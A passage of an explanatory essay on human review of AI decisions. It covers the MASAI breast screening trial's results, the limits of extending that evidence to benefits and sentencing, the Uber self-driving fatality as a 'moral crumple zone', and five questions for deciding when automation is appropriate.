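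The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to look at the marks only after reading the images. If the software failed to analyse an examination, it got the usual double reading.

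| | AI-supported screening | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The main purpose of the trial was to compare rates of *interval cancers*, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

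Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as "fewer missed cancer cases", which claims too much. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. The trial therefore shows that halving the reading for most mammograms did not make screening much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not whether it made screening better.

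Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following interval, so the additional detections also need to be interpreted with some caution. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the patient. Reassuringly, the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the least likely to need treatment.

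At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial did not test the software without them. The radiologists often disagreed with the software. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. In ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, Gommers cautions that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which helped. It used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, with mostly experienced readers. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method.

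### Why screening may not carry over to benefits or sentencing

The MASAI researchers could check their results because cancer eventually becomes apparent. Pathologists examined tissue from the women who were recalled, and a cancer registry recorded cases that screening had missed. A welfare office has no equivalent way to check its decisions. If it stops a payment and the claimant doesn't appeal, it may never learn whether she had done anything wrong.

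Courts have even less evidence of whether their decisions were right. When a judge sends someone to prison, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. For people who are released, the usual measure is a new arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. A sentence is also meant to be deserved, which no later event can confirm.

Serious misses are rare, so comparing how often they occur requires a large sample. The MASAI researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to compare interval cancer rates of less than two per 1,000. A court that sentences 1,000 people a year would take a century to reach that number, and the law and the software would change in the meantime.

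Mistakes also have different consequences. A woman recalled unnecessarily has a worrying wait, but further tests usually settle the question, while a suspended payment does harm immediately. Radiologists and patients want the same result, whereas an office under pressure to save money may gain from a wrongful refusal. Unlike tumours, people who commit fraud may learn what the software looks for and adapt to get a lower score. MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations and kept one, but removing a reviewer from an office with a single officer per case would leave nobody to review it.

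Some benefit decisions are closer to screening. For example, payroll records may show whether someone had undeclared wages. An office could then randomly assign cases to different forms of review and compare the errors, provided that payments continued during the trial.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation while the person suffers. One of its examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Newspapers blamed human error, and operators had indeed shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room did not show the reactor's water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which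 misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish opens her article with a more recent death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, describes what happened.

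The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when a crash became unavoidable, and relied on the operator instead. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

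The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation, and concluded that Uber had not done enough to prevent them. It listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the board's chair, who called the collision "the last link in a long chain" of the organisation's actions and decisions.

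The criminal case dealt with only one of those links. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

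The operator only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch the road. She could have prevented the death and bears some responsibility for it. But only Uber could decide whether the car would brake by itself, and the company could foresee that people who watch a self-driving car for hours will stop paying attention. She faced legal punishment, while Uber, which had made her the last safeguard, did not.

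If a benefits officer has 50 seconds per case and signs every suspension, she will be the first person questioned when one ruins a family. A manager who can't give reviewers enough time, information and authority should not use their signatures as a safeguard. The person who chose the tool and set the workload should sign for those choices, and an officer should sign only for what she could check. This also strengthens the accountability argument, since a claimant gains little when the person answering for a decision had no real influence on it.

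### Five questions for choosing

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer see an error in time to prevent the harm? | Review can work, if tests show that it does | Don't count review as a safeguard; use a tool with strong evidence of its own, or none |
| Can the organisation fully undo an error? | Automation with a quick and easy appeal is possible | Check before the decision takes effect, or don't use the tool |
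| Is there ground truth, a reliable way to learn which decisions were right? | Compare the tool, people and both together, and reduce review where results allow | Nobody can show that the tool is better, so don't let it decide |
| Would someone who had no say in choosing the tool bear the error? | Let software grant but not refuse, and give those people help to appeal | The organisation can accept more automation at its own risk |
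| Does a contestable human judgment matter in itself? | Have someone with the power to change the result hear the person first | Choose by errors, delay and cost |

The answers can't be added into a score, because one of them can rule out an arrangement that the others favour. For breast screening, having ground truth matters most, and it supports fewer readings as long as someone keeps counting the cancers that screening misses. If an office suspends a benefit, it can repay the money later but can't undo an eviction, and the claimant has a strong interest in being heard. Payments should continue until an officer has spoken to her, although software could still approve straightforward applications.

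Under the last question, a judge must decide the sentence, but that doesn't settle whether the judge should see a risk score. The supplier may be able to show that the score predicts arrests, but Green's test is whether judges make better decisions with it. If nobody can show that they do, the court should not use the score.
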